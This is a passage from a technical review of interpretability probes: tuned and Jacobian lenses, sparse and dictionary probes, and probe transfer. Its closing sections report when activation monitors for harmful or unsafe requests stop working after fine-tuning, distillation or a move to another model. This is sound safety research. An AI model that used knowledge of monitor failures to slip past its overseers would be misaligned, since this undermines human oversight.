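To find the useful rank, they rescaled the activations at both layers so that every direction had a variance of 1. They then matched directions in one layer with directions in the other, starting with the most strongly correlated pair. If the correlations are ρ₁, ρ₂ and so on, a linear map of rank r can explain at most this fraction of the variance in the rescaled later activation:

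(ρ₁² + … + ρᵣ²) / d

Transport efficiency is the share of this maximum that a fitted map achieves. For adjacent layers, efficiency kept rising almost in proportion to the rank, nearly up to full rank. Over 7 or 10 layers, it levelled off earlier and at a lower value. They summarise the number of directions involved by the effective dimension:

(Σ ρᵢ²)² / Σ ρᵢ⁴

This number was 2,198 for adjacent layers, 1,453 for layers 7 apart and 1,291 for layers 10 apart. Szablewski and Masiak recommend not setting the rank above it, because extra rank would mainly fit noise.

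The effective dimension measures how evenly the correlations are spread, not how strong they are. If all 2,304 squared correlations were 0.01, the effective dimension would be 2,304, although no linear map could explain more than 1% of the variance. Truncation may also cause part of the early levelling-off, since a map trained at the same rank might do better.

These dimensions are much higher than the rank of 64 that was enough for a lens on GPT-2 Small. One reason is that T has no separate identity term. The residual stream passes much of its content on unchanged, and T needs one unit of rank for every direction it copies. The targets also differ, since after rescaling, every direction of the later activation counts equally, including those that barely affect the next token.

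The maps' errors seem to have little effect on the network's output. Szablewski and Masiak replaced the true activations with predicted ones at 5 of 256 token positions and measured the increase in perplexity, a measure of how badly the model predicts text. For maps spanning fewer than 5 layers, the increase was less than 1.2% of the increase from setting the activations to zero. For maps spanning 10 layers, it was 7.1%. However, the other 251 positions kept their true activations.

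### The skip-ahead objection

A trained lens can show an answer at a layer where the model has not yet computed it. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, describe this as a tendency to "skip ahead". They tested lenses on Claude Sonnet 4.5, made by their company, Anthropic. One prompt required the model to identify Mars before reaching the answer, "red". The tuned lens showed "red" from 38% of the way through the network onwards. Their own method, the Jacobian lens, showed "color", then "Mars", then "red" at successive layers.

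A simple case shows how a linear map can do this. Suppose one coordinate of the activation, a, is 1 when a text is about Mars and 0 otherwise. A later layer adds a second coordinate for "red", which is 1 whenever a is above 0.5. The two coordinates are always equal in the training texts, so regression fits a weight of 1 from a to "red". The lens then shows "red" before the layer that computes it. Limiting the map's rank doesn't prevent this, because it takes only one weight.

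Belrose and colleagues tested whether the tuned lens depends on the same information as the model. They searched for the directions whose removal changed the lens's output most, then removed them from the model's activations. In one layer of Pythia 410M, the sizes of the effects on the lens and on the model had a rank correlation of 0.89. The lens's output and the model's output also changed in more similar ways with the tuned lens than with the logit lens. But a lens that skips ahead could pass both tests. In the Mars example, deleting *a* removes "red" from both the lens's output and the model's.

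A lens may predict the model's output before the model has computed it. This is not a problem for someone who only wants to predict the output early, but it makes the lens's output poor evidence about when the model computes an answer, or what it computes first.

A similar problem appears in models that process images. *LatentLens* (2026) compared lenses on the activations for parts of an image, scoring them by how interpretable their results were. The tuned lens beat the logit lens by 1.8 percentage points on one of four models and did worse on the other three. On one of those three, it did better in early layers but 31 to 44 points worse in layers 24 to 31. Training had started from the identity and penalised large corrections, which should have kept the tuned lens close to the logit lens.

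A low KL in early layers can also come entirely from the constant b, which is the same for every input. Gurnee and colleagues found that in the first third of Sonnet 4.5, the tuned lens's matrix was effectively the identity, so all of the tuned lens's advantage over the logit lens came from b. This seems to vary between models, since on GPT-2 Small, raising the rank from 1 to 384 lowered the KL for the first four layers from 1.75 to 0.93.

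### The Jacobian lens

The Jacobian lens has no training target. A Jacobian is a matrix of derivatives, which here describes how a tiny change in an intermediate activation would change the final one. Gurnee and colleagues averaged these matrices over 1,000 texts of 128 tokens each:

Jₗ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂hₗ,t over all texts and all positions t′ ≥ t

Jacobian lens(hₗ) = softmax(W_U norm(Jₗhₗ))

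The average includes the activation's effects on its own position and on later tokens (t′ > t). Setting Jₗ to the identity gives the logit lens.

Jₗ has as many entries as a dense tuned lens, but they are computed by averaging rather than fitted to match an answer. It also needs little data. With only 10 texts, the Jacobian lens beat both other lenses at finding intermediate concepts.

In the Mars example, the derivative of "red" with respect to a is zero at both a = 0 and a = 1, because a tiny change does not cross the threshold. The Jacobian lens would therefore show only "Mars". *A Review of Anthropic’s Global Workspace Paper*, which Anthropic commissioned, gives the same general explanation, that regression picks up concepts that later layers will compute, whereas a tiny change does not trigger those computations. However, the Jacobian lens does not exclude all such concepts. If the later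 layer made "red" proportional to a, the derivative would include it.

Gurnee and colleagues compared the three lenses on six sets of prompts with known intermediate concepts that appeared in neither the input nor the predicted output. The Jacobian lens ranked these concepts highest in all six sets. Its lead over the logit lens was modest in two sets and substantial in four, and the tuned lens came last. On multi-step questions, removing the Jacobian lens's direction for an intermediate concept changed the model's output about twice as much as removing the other lenses' directions. However, the tuned lens was the best at predicting the model's next token at every depth, and the Jacobian lens was the worst.

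Their work on longer words supports the idea that fitting a predictor causes a lens to skip ahead to the answer. The Jacobian lens has one direction per token, so it can show "blackmail" only as the fragment "black". To cover whole words, they built a "template lens" from the average activations just before each of about 12,700 words. This method fits a linear predictor of the next word, and it also sometimes skipped to the answer.

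According to *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, versions of the Jacobian lens restricted to the current token beat the logit lens only slightly in these tests, and the rest of the full lens's advantage comes from including effects on later tokens. The tuned lens uses regression and targets only the next token, while the Jacobian lens uses derivatives and covers many future tokens, so comparing the two doesn't separate the effects of these differences.

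The review also reports replicating the paper's core claims on Qwen 3.6 27B. On GPT-2, however, an independent reimplementation of the Jacobian lens did worse than the logit lens. The main test measured how highly each lens ranked the model's own top next token on 60 prompts. The Jacobian lens did worse at all 11 layers tested in GPT-2 Small and at 22 of 23 in GPT-2 Medium. Computing the average from 150 texts instead of 30 did not help.

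This result only partly contradicts Gurnee and colleagues, who also found the Jacobian lens worst at next-token prediction. The GPT-2 tests did not look for intermediate concepts, and the logit lens works unusually well on GPT-2. But the Jacobian lens also did worse at predicting the tokens two to five places further on, which is harder to explain because the method includes effects on later tokens.

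In a variant of the GPT-2 test that set all but the largest 1% of Jₗ's entries to zero, the Jacobian lens appeared to win at 7 of 11 layers. But it had only nine different top tokens across the 60 prompts, all of them filler such as commas and spaces. Common tokens are often correct, so a lens can score well even if its output barely depends on its input. Comparing every lens with one that outputs the same distribution for all inputs would reveal this.

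## Sparse probes on neurons and dictionary features

A sparse probe gives non-zero weight to only a few coordinates of an activation. This is a different constraint from limiting rank. A yes/no probe with 4,096 non-zero weights has rank 1 but isn't sparse, while a four-class probe that uses only three neurons is very sparse but can have a weight matrix of rank 3.

Researchers use sparse probes mainly to find out which neurons respond to a property, but sparsity also limits overfitting.

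### Which axes to use

A probe is sparse only relative to a set of axes, because rotating the axes can spread a single non-zero weight over every coordinate. The residual stream has no privileged basis, so *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) trained sparse probes on the neurons inside MLP layers. An MLP layer applies a non-linear function to each neuron separately, so rotating the neurons' values before that step would change the layer's output. Individual neurons are therefore more likely to mean something on their own.

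An experiment on compound words such as "social security" in early layers of Pythia 1B compared the 50 most predictive neurons in a layer with the 50 most predictive coordinates after the activations were multiplied by a random matrix. The neurons predicted the compound words better.

### How much capacity the choice adds

Choosing k of d coordinates can convey up to log₂ C(d, k) bits of information about the labels, or 98 bits for 10 of 4,096 coordinates. By Cover's count, a probe on any fixed set of 10 coordinates can fit at most about 2⁶¹ labellings of 300 prompts. Multiplying by the number of possible sets raises this limit to about 2¹⁵⁹ for a probe that can choose its coordinates, so the choice can add more capacity than the weights do. The limit is still far below the 2³⁰⁰ labellings that a dense probe can fit, but it is about the same as for a probe on 37 fixed coordinates.

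A realistic size for the learned dictionaries described below is 131,072 coordinates. For a probe that picks 16 of them, the choice alone takes 228 bits. The weights bring the total above 300 bits, so this count no longer rules out the probe being able to fit every labelling of the 300 prompts.

Even a probe that uses a single coordinate can overfit through the choice. Suppose a researcher labels 100 prompts by tossing a coin, and each coordinate amounts to an independent guess at the labels. The best of 4,096 coordinates will typically match about 68 of the 100 labels, and the best of 131,072 about 72. On new prompts, both will be right only half the time. (Real coordinates are correlated, which makes the effect smaller.)

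The selection therefore has to use only the training data. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) does this by repeating the selection and the standardisation within each training fold of its cross-validation.

### Ways to choose neurons

An L1 penalty adds λ times the sum of the weights' absolute values to the training loss. It sets small weights to exactly zero, as the nuclear norm penalty does with small singular values. It also shrinks the remaining weights, so Gurnee and colleagues retrained a probe on the selected neurons.

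A faster method ranks neurons by the difference between their average values in the two classes and keeps the top k. The method scores each neuron separately. In the earlier example with the activation (S + N, N), the second coordinate has the same average in both classes, so it would rank last, although a probe needs it to cancel the noise.

Finding the best subset of neurons is NP-hard in general, so no known method does it quickly in every case. Gurnee and colleagues used an algorithm that can prove it has found the best subset, but they ran it on only 50 preselected neurons with a one-minute limit per run, and it often ran out of time.

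They compared these methods on seven Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. The probes predicted over 100 yes/no properties, including parts of speech, programming languages and the occupations of people named in the text. The scores are F1, which penalises both misses and false alarms:

| Selection method | 1 neuron | 2 neurons | 4 neurons | 8 neurons | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
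| Random | 0.573 | 0.629 | 0.690 | 0.755 | 0.3 |
| Class difference | 0.832 | 0.857 | 0.874 | 0.890 | 0.3 |
| Mutual information | 0.831 | 0.851 | 0.869 | 0.886 | 32.2 |
| L1 penalty | 0.818 | 0.853 | 0.882 | 0.906 | 7.8 |
| Exact search | 0.831 | 0.861 | 0.884 | 0.902 | 53.0 |

One well-chosen neuron did better than eight random ones. Ranking neurons by class difference was about 180 times faster than exact search and at most 1.2 points worse at the sizes shown. All the scores are somewhat inflated, because Gurnee and colleagues reported the layer with the best held-out score. They also tested only the 1,024 neurons per layer with the largest class differences, so the "random" neurons were probably better than neurons drawn at random from the whole layer.

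Some properties had no sparse solution. For example, probes with few neurons could barely distinguish true factual statements from false ones, and accuracy kept rising up to about 1,024 neurons, where it reached 90%. Gurnee and colleagues suspect that even this probe detected unexpected words rather than falsehood.

### A probe for any subset of dimensions

Scoring neurons together would find useful combinations that a ranking misses, but it usually requires training many probes. Choosing 50 of BERT's 768 dimensions by repeatedly adding the one that helps most would take about 37,000 probes. Torroba Hennigen, Williams and Cotterell (2020), in *Intrinsic Probing through Dimension Selection*, avoid this with a probe they train only once.

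For each value v of a property (such as past or present tense), they fit a Gaussian distribution to the vectors of words with that value. It has a mean μᵥ and a covariance matrix Σᵥ, and the probe's prediction is

p(v | h) ∝ p(v) × N(h; μᵥ, Σᵥ)

where N is the Gaussian density. To get the probe for a subset of dimensions, one simply deletes the other entries of μᵥ and the other rows and columns of Σᵥ. Torroba Hennigen and colleagues added dimensions one at a time according to the probe's likelihood on validation data, then measured the result on test data.

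They applied this to grammatical properties such as tense, number and case in 36 languages. On average, about 35 dimensions of BERT's last layer were enough to capture most of the information they could extract, compared with about 10 for fastText's word vectors.

These numbers depend on the axes and on how well a Gaussian describes the vectors. For some properties, the estimated information fell as dimensions were added, although the true information can't fall, so the reported figure is the best estimate from any subset so far. *A Latent-Variable Model for Intrinsic Probing* (2022) found that the Gaussian probe did well with few dimensions but fell far behind newer probes as the number grew. It attributes the early success to the Gaussian probe's curved boundaries, so a linear probe might need more dimensions to do equally well.

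### What a selected neuron responds to

A neuron that predicts a property well may also respond to many unrelated things. Gurnee and colleagues found many neurons that almost perfectly separated a compound word, such as "prime factors", from phrases containing only one of its two words. On a wider range of text, the same neurons responded to many unrelated phrases. Such neurons, called polysemantic, are unavoidable if a layer represents more features than it has neurons, which is called superposition.

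A few polysemantic neurons can together identify a phrase. Gurnee and colleagues found three neurons that all responded to "social security" but otherwise mostly to different phrases. The sum of their activations separated "social security" almost perfectly from every other combination of tokens the researchers observed.

A high F1 score can also hide other uses of a neuron if the dataset contains few examples of them. One neuron detected the titles of scientific papers with an F1 above 0.95, but titles accounted for less than half of its activations. Most of the rest were section headings, which were too rare among the randomly chosen negative examples to affect the score.

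If one neuron predicts a property badly but several predict it well, the model may represent the property in superposition, or the property may combine narrower ones that each have their own neuron. For example, a probe for athletes could combine neurons for basketball, baseball and other sports. One can test for the second case by checking whether the neurons activate for the same people or different ones.

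Deleting a neuron, by setting its activation to zero, gives some evidence about whether the network uses it. In the smallest Pythia model, deleting a neuron that responded to French raised the prediction loss on French text by 8% on average and barely changed the loss on other languages. In the largest model, deleting a similar neuron raised the loss by only 0.2%. Larger models may have other neurons that do the same job, and a probe restricted to the fewest possible neurons can miss them.

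### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder tries to replace polysemantic neurons with coordinates that each have one meaning. It learns, without labels, to re-express an activation h as a list of features z and then reconstruct h from them:

z = f(W_enc h + b_enc)
ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec

There are many more features than dimensions in h, and the function f sets most features to zero for any given input. Training makes the reconstruction ĥ as close to h as possible. Each feature adds a multiple of its own direction to ĥ, and the full set of directions is the dictionary.

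A dictionary probe is a linear probe on z, usually restricted to k features. It is not linear in h, because f is non-linear. Training the dictionary requires no labels, so the dictionary can't overfit to them, but choosing features from it can.

A large dictionary may contain predictive features even if training has not found meaningful ones. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested this on Gemma-2-2B with dictionaries of 73,728 features. Some of the dictionaries had components frozen at random values. For each concept, such as a person's profession or a text's language, they used the single best feature as a probe. At one setting, where guessing gives 50% accuracy, these probes reached 70% with a fully trained dictionary, 70% with a random decoder and a trained encoder, and 65% with random encoder directions.

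Korznikov and colleagues conclude that dictionary size alone can inflate sparse-probing scores, since some of the tens of thousands of features will match a concept by chance. Unlike a probe that fits noise in the labels, these features can also work on new examples, because a random direction can carry real information. One predictive feature is therefore weak evidence that the dictionary has isolated the concept.

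### Dictionary probes against dense probes

If dictionary features correspond to real concepts, they should help most when labels are few or unreliable. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* on 113 yes/no datasets, mainly with activations from Gemma-2-9B. Their dictionary probes used the 16 or 128 features that differed most between the two classes. They compared these with five kinds of probe on the original activations: logistic regression with a ridge penalty, logistic regression on the top principal components, nearest neighbours, boosted decision trees and a small neural network. They tried ten settings for each.

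They then tested whether adding dictionary probes to a researcher's options would help. For each dataset, they picked the method with the best validation AUROC and recorded its test AUROC, with and without dictionary probes among the candidates. With up to 1,024 balanced training examples, a dictionary probe was picked for 14 of the 113 datasets, and including dictionary probes slightly lowered the average test AUROC.

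Dictionary probes also gave no meaningful average gain under harder conditions, whether with as few as 2 training examples or with positive examples making up from 5% to 95% of the data. Validation data was unreliable for wrong labels and changed inputs, so Kantamneni and colleagues compared one dictionary probe with ridge-penalised logistic regression. The dictionary probe did no better when they flipped up to half of the training labels, and it often did worse on eight datasets with altered test inputs, such as text in another language.

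The task in one of those datasets was to detect whether a sentence contained the phrase "living room". A single dictionary feature had an AUROC of 0.99 on the English sentences but only 0.64 on their French translations, because it did not respond to the French phrase at all. An interpretable feature can therefore be narrower than the concept the researcher has in mind.

A low-capacity probe can reproduce fewer of a dataset's wrong labels but also fewer of its correct ones. In a sample of CoLA, a dataset of sentences labelled as grammatical or not, about 25% of the labels disagreed with the majority vote of three large language models. On those sentences, a single dictionary feature agreed with the vote more often than a 128-feature probe did, and logistic regression agreed least often. But all three were about equally accurate over all sentences, judged by the same vote, so the single feature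 must have done worse on the sentences whose labels matched the vote.

### Pooling and later results

Earlier work by Bricken and colleagues had found a slight advantage for dictionary probes. They pooled each feature over the prompt by taking its highest value at any token, whereas Kantamneni and colleagues used only the last token in their main tests. Pooling turned out to matter, but so did the choice of baseline:

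| Dictionary probe | Dense probes it had to beat | Datasets where it won |
|---|---|---|
| Last token | Last token | 2.2% |
| Pooled | Last token | 19.6% |
| Last token or pooled | Last token or attention | 8.7% |

The pooled tests used 60 of the datasets. More than half of the apparent advantage disappeared once the dense probes could also read the whole prompt.

*Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* (Tillman and Mossing, 2025) reports more favourable results from OpenAI. The study used GPT-4o activations and a dictionary of about 512,000 features to detect harassment, violence, wrong answers and the sentiment of film reviews. With pooling and 1,000 selected features, dictionary probes generally beat last-token probes on the original activations. For harassment, even 10 features were competitive with plenty of training data. On sentiment,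 however, pooled probes did worse with few examples, probably because the last token already held most of the signal.

They did not compare pooled dictionary probes with attention probes, so their results do not contradict those of Kantamneni and colleagues. They also found that in two of four tests, dictionary probes did worse on unfamiliar data than last-token probes with the same score on familiar data. Max-pooling the original activations lowered performance. This fits with the residual stream having no privileged basis, which means the maximum of a single coordinate tells us little.

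*Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a critical survey, also argues that the positive and negative results can both be right, because the studies differ in more than pooling. It proposes holding the model, layer, data split and tuning budget fixed while varying pooling, feature selection and classifier type.

Dictionary features have helped more clearly in image networks. *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* (2025) reports that classifiers trained on dictionary features beat those trained on the original activations when the test images came from a different distribution. It speculates that training the dictionary on ImageNet, a large photograph collection, made the classes easier to fit. Dictionary features may therefore help more when the dictionary was trained on data close to the task.

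### Writing a probe as a sum of examples

A probe can also be sparse in the examples it uses instead of the coordinates. At the minimum of a ridge-penalised loss, the gradient of the penalty, λw, must cancel the gradient of the average loss, which is a weighted sum of the training activations. The probe's direction is therefore also a weighted sum of them:

w = a₁h₁ + a₂h₂ + … + a_N h_N

With 300 training prompts, a probe direction written as a weighted sum of their activations can have 300 terms. Leask and Al Moubayed present a method that uses as few as 10 activations while maintaining the probe's performance on the task. Such a probe has rank 1 and may use every neuron, but a researcher can read the 10 prompts that produced those activations. The selection also adds capacity, because choosing 10 of 300 prompts can convey up to 60 bits about the labels.

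Leask and Al Moubayed also report that these probes are invariant to affine transformations of the activation space, which change every activation h to Mh + c for some matrix M and constant vector c. An ordinary probe's weights can stop working after such a change. With the sum, one can run the same ten texts through the changed model and combine their new activations using the old coefficients. If the coefficients add up to zero, c cancels and the result is Mw, the original direction carried into the new space. (Dot products with the new activations then match the old ones if M is a rotation. For other invertible matrices, one also has to correct for the activations' covariance.)

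They used this to study why a probe trained on a base model can fail on a fine-tuned version of it. They found that in some cases, simple transformations of parts of the activation space caused part of the failure, and the structure of that space had changed less than other methods indicated. When a probe fails after fine-tuning, rebuilding its direction from the same texts may therefore be worth trying before collecting new labels.

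## Transfer of probes across layers and models

A researcher can apply a linear probe to any activations with the same number of dimensions as those it was trained on. All layers of a transformer's residual stream have the same width, so a probe trained at one layer can score activations from any other. Later models fine-tuned from the same base model usually keep that width too. If the old probe still works, researchers don't have to collect labels again.

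### Layer-transfer matrices

The entry in row i and column j of a layer-transfer matrix is the held-out score of a probe trained at layer i and applied to layer j, so the diagonal contains the usual same-layer scores. The matrix need not be symmetric. Suppose layer 10 carries a property in coordinate 1, and by layer 20 a clearer copy has appeared in coordinate 2. A probe trained at layer 10 still works at layer 20, but a probe trained at layer 20 relies on coordinate 2 and fails at layer 10.

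The cosine between two probes' weight vectors measures something else, because it ignores the activations. Suppose activations have two independent coordinates with standard deviations of 1 and 0.01. Probes with weights (1, 3) and (1, −3) have a cosine of −0.8, yet their scores have a correlation of 0.998, since the second coordinate hardly varies. If its standard deviation were 100 instead, probes with weights (1, 0) and (1, 0.1) would have a cosine of 0.995 and scores with a correlation of only 0.1. (Measures of similarity that take the activations' covariance into account avoid this problem.)

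In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) found that probes trained on different personas partly transferred between them, even though the probes' weight vectors had low cosine similarity. They had the language model Gemma-3-27B choose between pairs of tasks, used its choices to compute a utility score for each task, and trained ridge-penalised probes to predict the scores from its activations. They repeated this for seven personas, most of them set by a prompt, such as a mathematician or a villain. The probes' weight vectors had an average cosine of 0.09, but when they applied one persona's probe to another's activations, its predictions correlated with the second persona's utilities at about 0.44 on average.

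### Why transfer works between some layers and not others

For a later layer j, the activation is the one at layer i plus everything the layers in between have added. Call that sum u. The score of a probe from layer i is then

w·hⱼ = w·hᵢ + w·u

When a probe w is applied to a later layer, its score is the old score plus w·u, where u is what the layers in between added to the residual stream. The probe transfers if w·u is small or moves scores towards the correct label. It fails if w·u cancels the old signal or varies widely for reasons unrelated to the label. u is usually smaller between neighbouring layers, and the last layers may add terms that serve mainly to predict the next token. Even if u doesn't change how the scores are ranked, it can shift them all by the same amount, which makes a fixed threshold wrong.

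Gilg and colleagues trained preference probes at 20 layers of Gemma-3-27B. The probes' predictions already had a correlation of about 0.6 with held-out utilities at layer 2, and the correlation peaked at 0.83 around layer 30. The probes formed two groups by cosine similarity, layers 2 to 17 and layers 29 to 59, with early probes nearly perpendicular to late ones. Probes trained at layer 26 or later predicted well at every other layer in that range, but transfer between the early and late halves was poor.

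Gilg and colleagues describe the late probes as reading a single stable axis. This describes the probes' predictions fairly well, but the directions of some pairs of late probes were about 60° apart (cosine near 0.5). Probes may fail to transfer between the early and late halves because the model moves the same information to a new direction, or because early probes rely on cruder cues such as the task's topic. The direction influences the model most at different layers from those where probes transfer best. Adding it to the activations changed the model's choices mainly at layers 17 to 26 and had little effect beyond layer 35.

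Probes for numbers transfer much more widely. Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers*, trained probes to identify which number from 0 to 999 a token stands for. Their probe reduces the activation to a list of features zₖ and gives the value r the score

s(r) = Σₖ aₖ sin(φₖ + fₖ r) zₖ

The factored 1,000-class probe needs only three parameters per feature on its output side (an amplitude, a phase and a frequency) instead of 1,000. The test used numbers missing from the training data, so the probe could not succeed by memorising a code for each one.

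In Llama 3.2 1B, a probe trained at one layer worked at nearby and distant layers, except the first and last. In six models, probes trained on all layers but one were close to 100% accurate on the omitted layer when it was an intermediate layer. Attention outputs largely disrupted the sine pattern and the MLPs mostly restored it, but the residual stream contributed most to keeping it constant across layers.

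A number is a property of the current token, so it is available to the model from the start, whereas the model has to compute a preference. This may explain some of the contrast with Gemma's preference probes. But the residual stream cannot be carrying the token's embedding forward unchanged, or probes would also transfer to and from the first layer. The sine probe's strict form may also help it ignore features specific to one layer, so the difference between the two studies may not come only from the properties being probed.

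### One probe for many layers

A single probe trained on all layers has one weight vector instead of one per layer. It can be accurate on those layers even if they don't share a direction for the property it reads. Suppose the property lies along coordinate 1 at layer 10 and coordinate 2 at layer 40, with only noise in the other coordinate. A probe with weights (1, 1) reads the property at both layers, though it also picks up the noise. These weights average the two directions, and the probe would fail at a layer where the property lies along coordinate 3.

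Testing on a layer left out of the training data, as Štefánik and colleagues did, helps to distinguish these cases. But if the training data include both neighbouring layers, success may show only that the direction changes gradually. Leaving out a block of consecutive layers would be a stricter test. For numbers, transfer between distant layers already makes gradual change an unlikely explanation.

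Pooling 40 layers for 300 prompts gives 12,000 activations, but still only 300 independent labels. If each prompt's 40 activations were identical, a pooled probe on 4,096 dimensions could fit any labelling of the prompts, just as a single-layer probe can. If they were unrelated, the probe would have to separate 12,000 independent points, and by Cover's count it would almost never manage this for random labels. Pooling therefore limits overfitting most when the layers differ, which is also when a common probe is likely to lose the most accuracy. As with other related examples, all activations from one prompt must stay on the same side of the train–test split.

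### Choosing a layer and a module

A probe can read activations from inside a layer as well as from the residual stream at its end. *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module* (Odonnat, Gnassounou et al., 2026) compared eight points within each layer, including the outputs of attention, the MLP and the two normalisation steps. The comparison used more than 144,000 evaluations of linear probes on 15 image models and 9 language models.

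The language-model results are average accuracies on 24 text-classification tasks, with probes on the last layer's residual stream as the baseline. The best fixed choice identified was 60% of the way through the network, at the second normalisation step, which rescales the residual stream just before the MLP. Probes there gained an average of 2.44 percentage points over this baseline, while probes on the residual stream at the same depth gained about 0.5.

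They also compared these gains with the best possible gain, found by trying every layer and reading point. On average, the fixed choice achieved 86% of the best possible gain, compared with 39% for the residual stream at each model's best layer. Both the fixed choice and the best possible gain were selected using test scores, so these figures are somewhat optimistic. But the fixed choice helped in all nine models, by 2.0 to 3.5 points.

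The normalised activation has as many dimensions as the residual stream, so extra weights cannot explain the advantage. One possible reason is that the probes read an average over all tokens of a text. Without normalisation, a few tokens with very long activation vectors can dominate that average. If so, the advantage should shrink for probes that read a single token.

In image models, the best place to read activations was most often inside the MLP, just after its non-linear function. Reading from this point in the last layer achieved 42% of the best possible gain. Activations there generally have more dimensions than the residual stream, so the probe's greater capacity may explain part of that result.

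### Reusing a probe after fine-tuning or distillation

Developers regularly replace a model with a successor trained from it. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) tested whether a probe for harmful requests still works on the successor. He trained probes on four base models and applied them, unchanged, to two successors of each. The successors were the developer's instruction-tuned chat model and a distilled model, made by fine-tuning the base on 800,000 samples produced with the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1.

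The prompts came from XSTest, which has 250 safe and 200 unsafe requests that use the same alarming words, such as "kill" in a question about a computer process and in one about a person. Tsatsos held out whole types of prompt for testing and chose layers using only the training types. He also measured the angle between each base model's safety direction (the average unsafe activation minus the average safe one) and its successor's. In the table, "reused" is the AUROC of the base model's probe on the successor, and "own" is that of a new probe trained on the successor:

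| Base model | AUROC on base | Distilled: reused | Distilled: own | Distilled: angle | Tuned: reused | Tuned: own | Tuned: angle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.878 | 0.875 | 0.881 | 34.9° | 0.872 | 0.899 | 33.6° |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.908 | 0.897 | 0.930 | 35.1° | 0.925 | 0.948 | 24.2° |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.899 | 0.903 | 0.923 | 31.2° | 0.926 | 0.951 | 17.4° |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.931 | 0.942 | 0.958 | 30.5° | 0.938 | 0.948 | 17.1° |

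The safety direction turned by 17° to 35°, but the reused probe's AUROC changed by only −0.011 to +0.027. On a second set of prompts, from the OR-Bench benchmark, it changed by −0.015 to +0.053.

A 35° turn in the safety direction lowers a reused probe's AUROC less than the angle might suggest. Suppose the safe and unsafe activations form two round clouds of equal size, and the successor's safety direction is at an angle θ to the probe's. Along the probe's direction, the distance between the clouds' centres is cos θ times the distance along the successor's own direction, while their spread is the same. For the distilled Llama model, cos θ is 0.82, which would lower the AUROC from 0.930, the score of the model's own probe, to about 0.886. This is close to the reused probe's actual score of 0.897.

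In all four distilled models, the reused probe kept 88 to 98% of the separation, more than the 82 to 86% this calculation predicts. Tsatsos illustrates a possible reason with a sketch in which the safety direction turns partly into a direction along which the prompts barely vary, so the old boundary still passes between the two groups of prompts. The angle reflects change in every direction, but a probe's output depends only on movement along its own weight vector. The evidence for this explanation is weak, since it comes from four models and the instruction-tuned successors did not show the same pattern.

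The comparison with the base model also understates the loss. Every successor was easier to probe than its base, so a reused probe could match its old score and still score lower than a new probe trained on the successor. The shortfall was between 0.006 and 0.033.

The angle did not predict how well a probe transferred. Tsatsos also built 38 directions from labels unrelated to safety, such as whether a prompt begins with "How", and distillation rotated most of them by similar amounts. The old threshold can also stop working even when AUROC is stable. At their default threshold, the probes flagged 29 to 42% of OR-Bench's harmless but alarming prompts on the base models and 38 to 68% on the distilled models.

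Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, found that reused probes fail much more often after LoRA or QLoRA fine-tuning than after quantisation. Duan tested probes for four properties on two models after twelve kinds of update, counting a drop in AUROC of 0.05 or more as large. Quantisation, which stores a model's weights with fewer bits, caused large drops in 1 to 3% of cases. LoRA, which fine-tunes a model by adding a trained low-rank matrix to its weight matrices, caused them in 43%, and QLoRA, which does the same on a quantised model, caused them in 54%. The cases overlap heavily because they include the same probe at several layers and with several training subsamples.

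How often large drops occurred depended as much on the property being detected as on the update. Across all updates, large drops occurred in 57% of cases for probes that detect private information, 36% for harmful requests, 21% for high-stakes situations and 8% for unsafe requests in XSTest. Tsatsos's main test used the same XSTest prompts as this most stable of Duan's four tasks, so Tsatsos's results may not carry over to other properties.

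New probes trained on the updated models recovered most of the lost accuracy, so fine-tuning had mostly moved the signal rather than erased it. Duan also realigned the updated activations with the old ones without using labels, which repaired all 111 cases that needed it in a targeted test. A developer could therefore try realignment after every fine-tuning run, but would still need some labelled examples to check the result.

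Fine-tuning can also change what a probe is supposed to predict. Gilg and colleagues fine-tuned the larger model Qwen-3.5-122B to take on a sadistic persona. The original model's preference probe had a correlation of 0.94 with that model's preferences but −0.10 with the sadistic model's. A probe from the sadistic model had a correlation of 0.71 with that model's preferences and 0.05 with the original model's. This is a harder test than Tsatsos's, where each prompt kept the same label.

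### Anchors for unrelated models

Two models trained separately don't share a coordinate system, even if their activations have the same number of dimensions. Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, show that probes fail when transferred directly between such models. They trained probes on Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, which both have 32 layers and 4,096 dimensions, to predict either the model's answer to a multiple-choice question or the correct answer. When applied to the other model, the probes had an average AUROC of 0.480. Individual results ranged from 0.20 to 0.70, so some probes mostly ranked negative examples above positive ones.

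Their solution is to describe each activation by its angles to a fixed set of reference examples, called anchors:

r(x) = [angle(h(x), h(a₁)), …, angle(h(x), h(aₖ))]

Every model processes the same anchors a₁ to aₖ, so coordinate 7 is always the angle to anchor 7, whatever the model's width. Rotating or uniformly rescaling a model's activations leaves these angles unchanged. Stretching some directions more than others changes them, so anchoring cannot remove every difference between two models. Bakker and Louizos joined the activations from all layers into one vector before measuring the angles, to avoid having to choose matching layers.

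With 300 anchors, the average AUROC between Llama and Mistral rose to 0.940. The new model needs no labels, only one pass over the anchors. Anchored probes also did about as well as ordinary ones within a single model, despite having far fewer inputs. Probes with fewer inputs can still overfit. The safety tests used all 600 training prompts as anchors, which by Cover's count gives a linear probe enough inputs to fit any labelling of those prompts.

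Transfer was less complete in the safety tests, where the probes predicted whether a separate safety model would judge a reply unsafe. On the BeaverTails dataset, the AUROC was 0.949 within a model and 0.864 after transfer. Bakker and Louizos chose the source model for each transfer by checking which model's probe worked best on the other labelled models.

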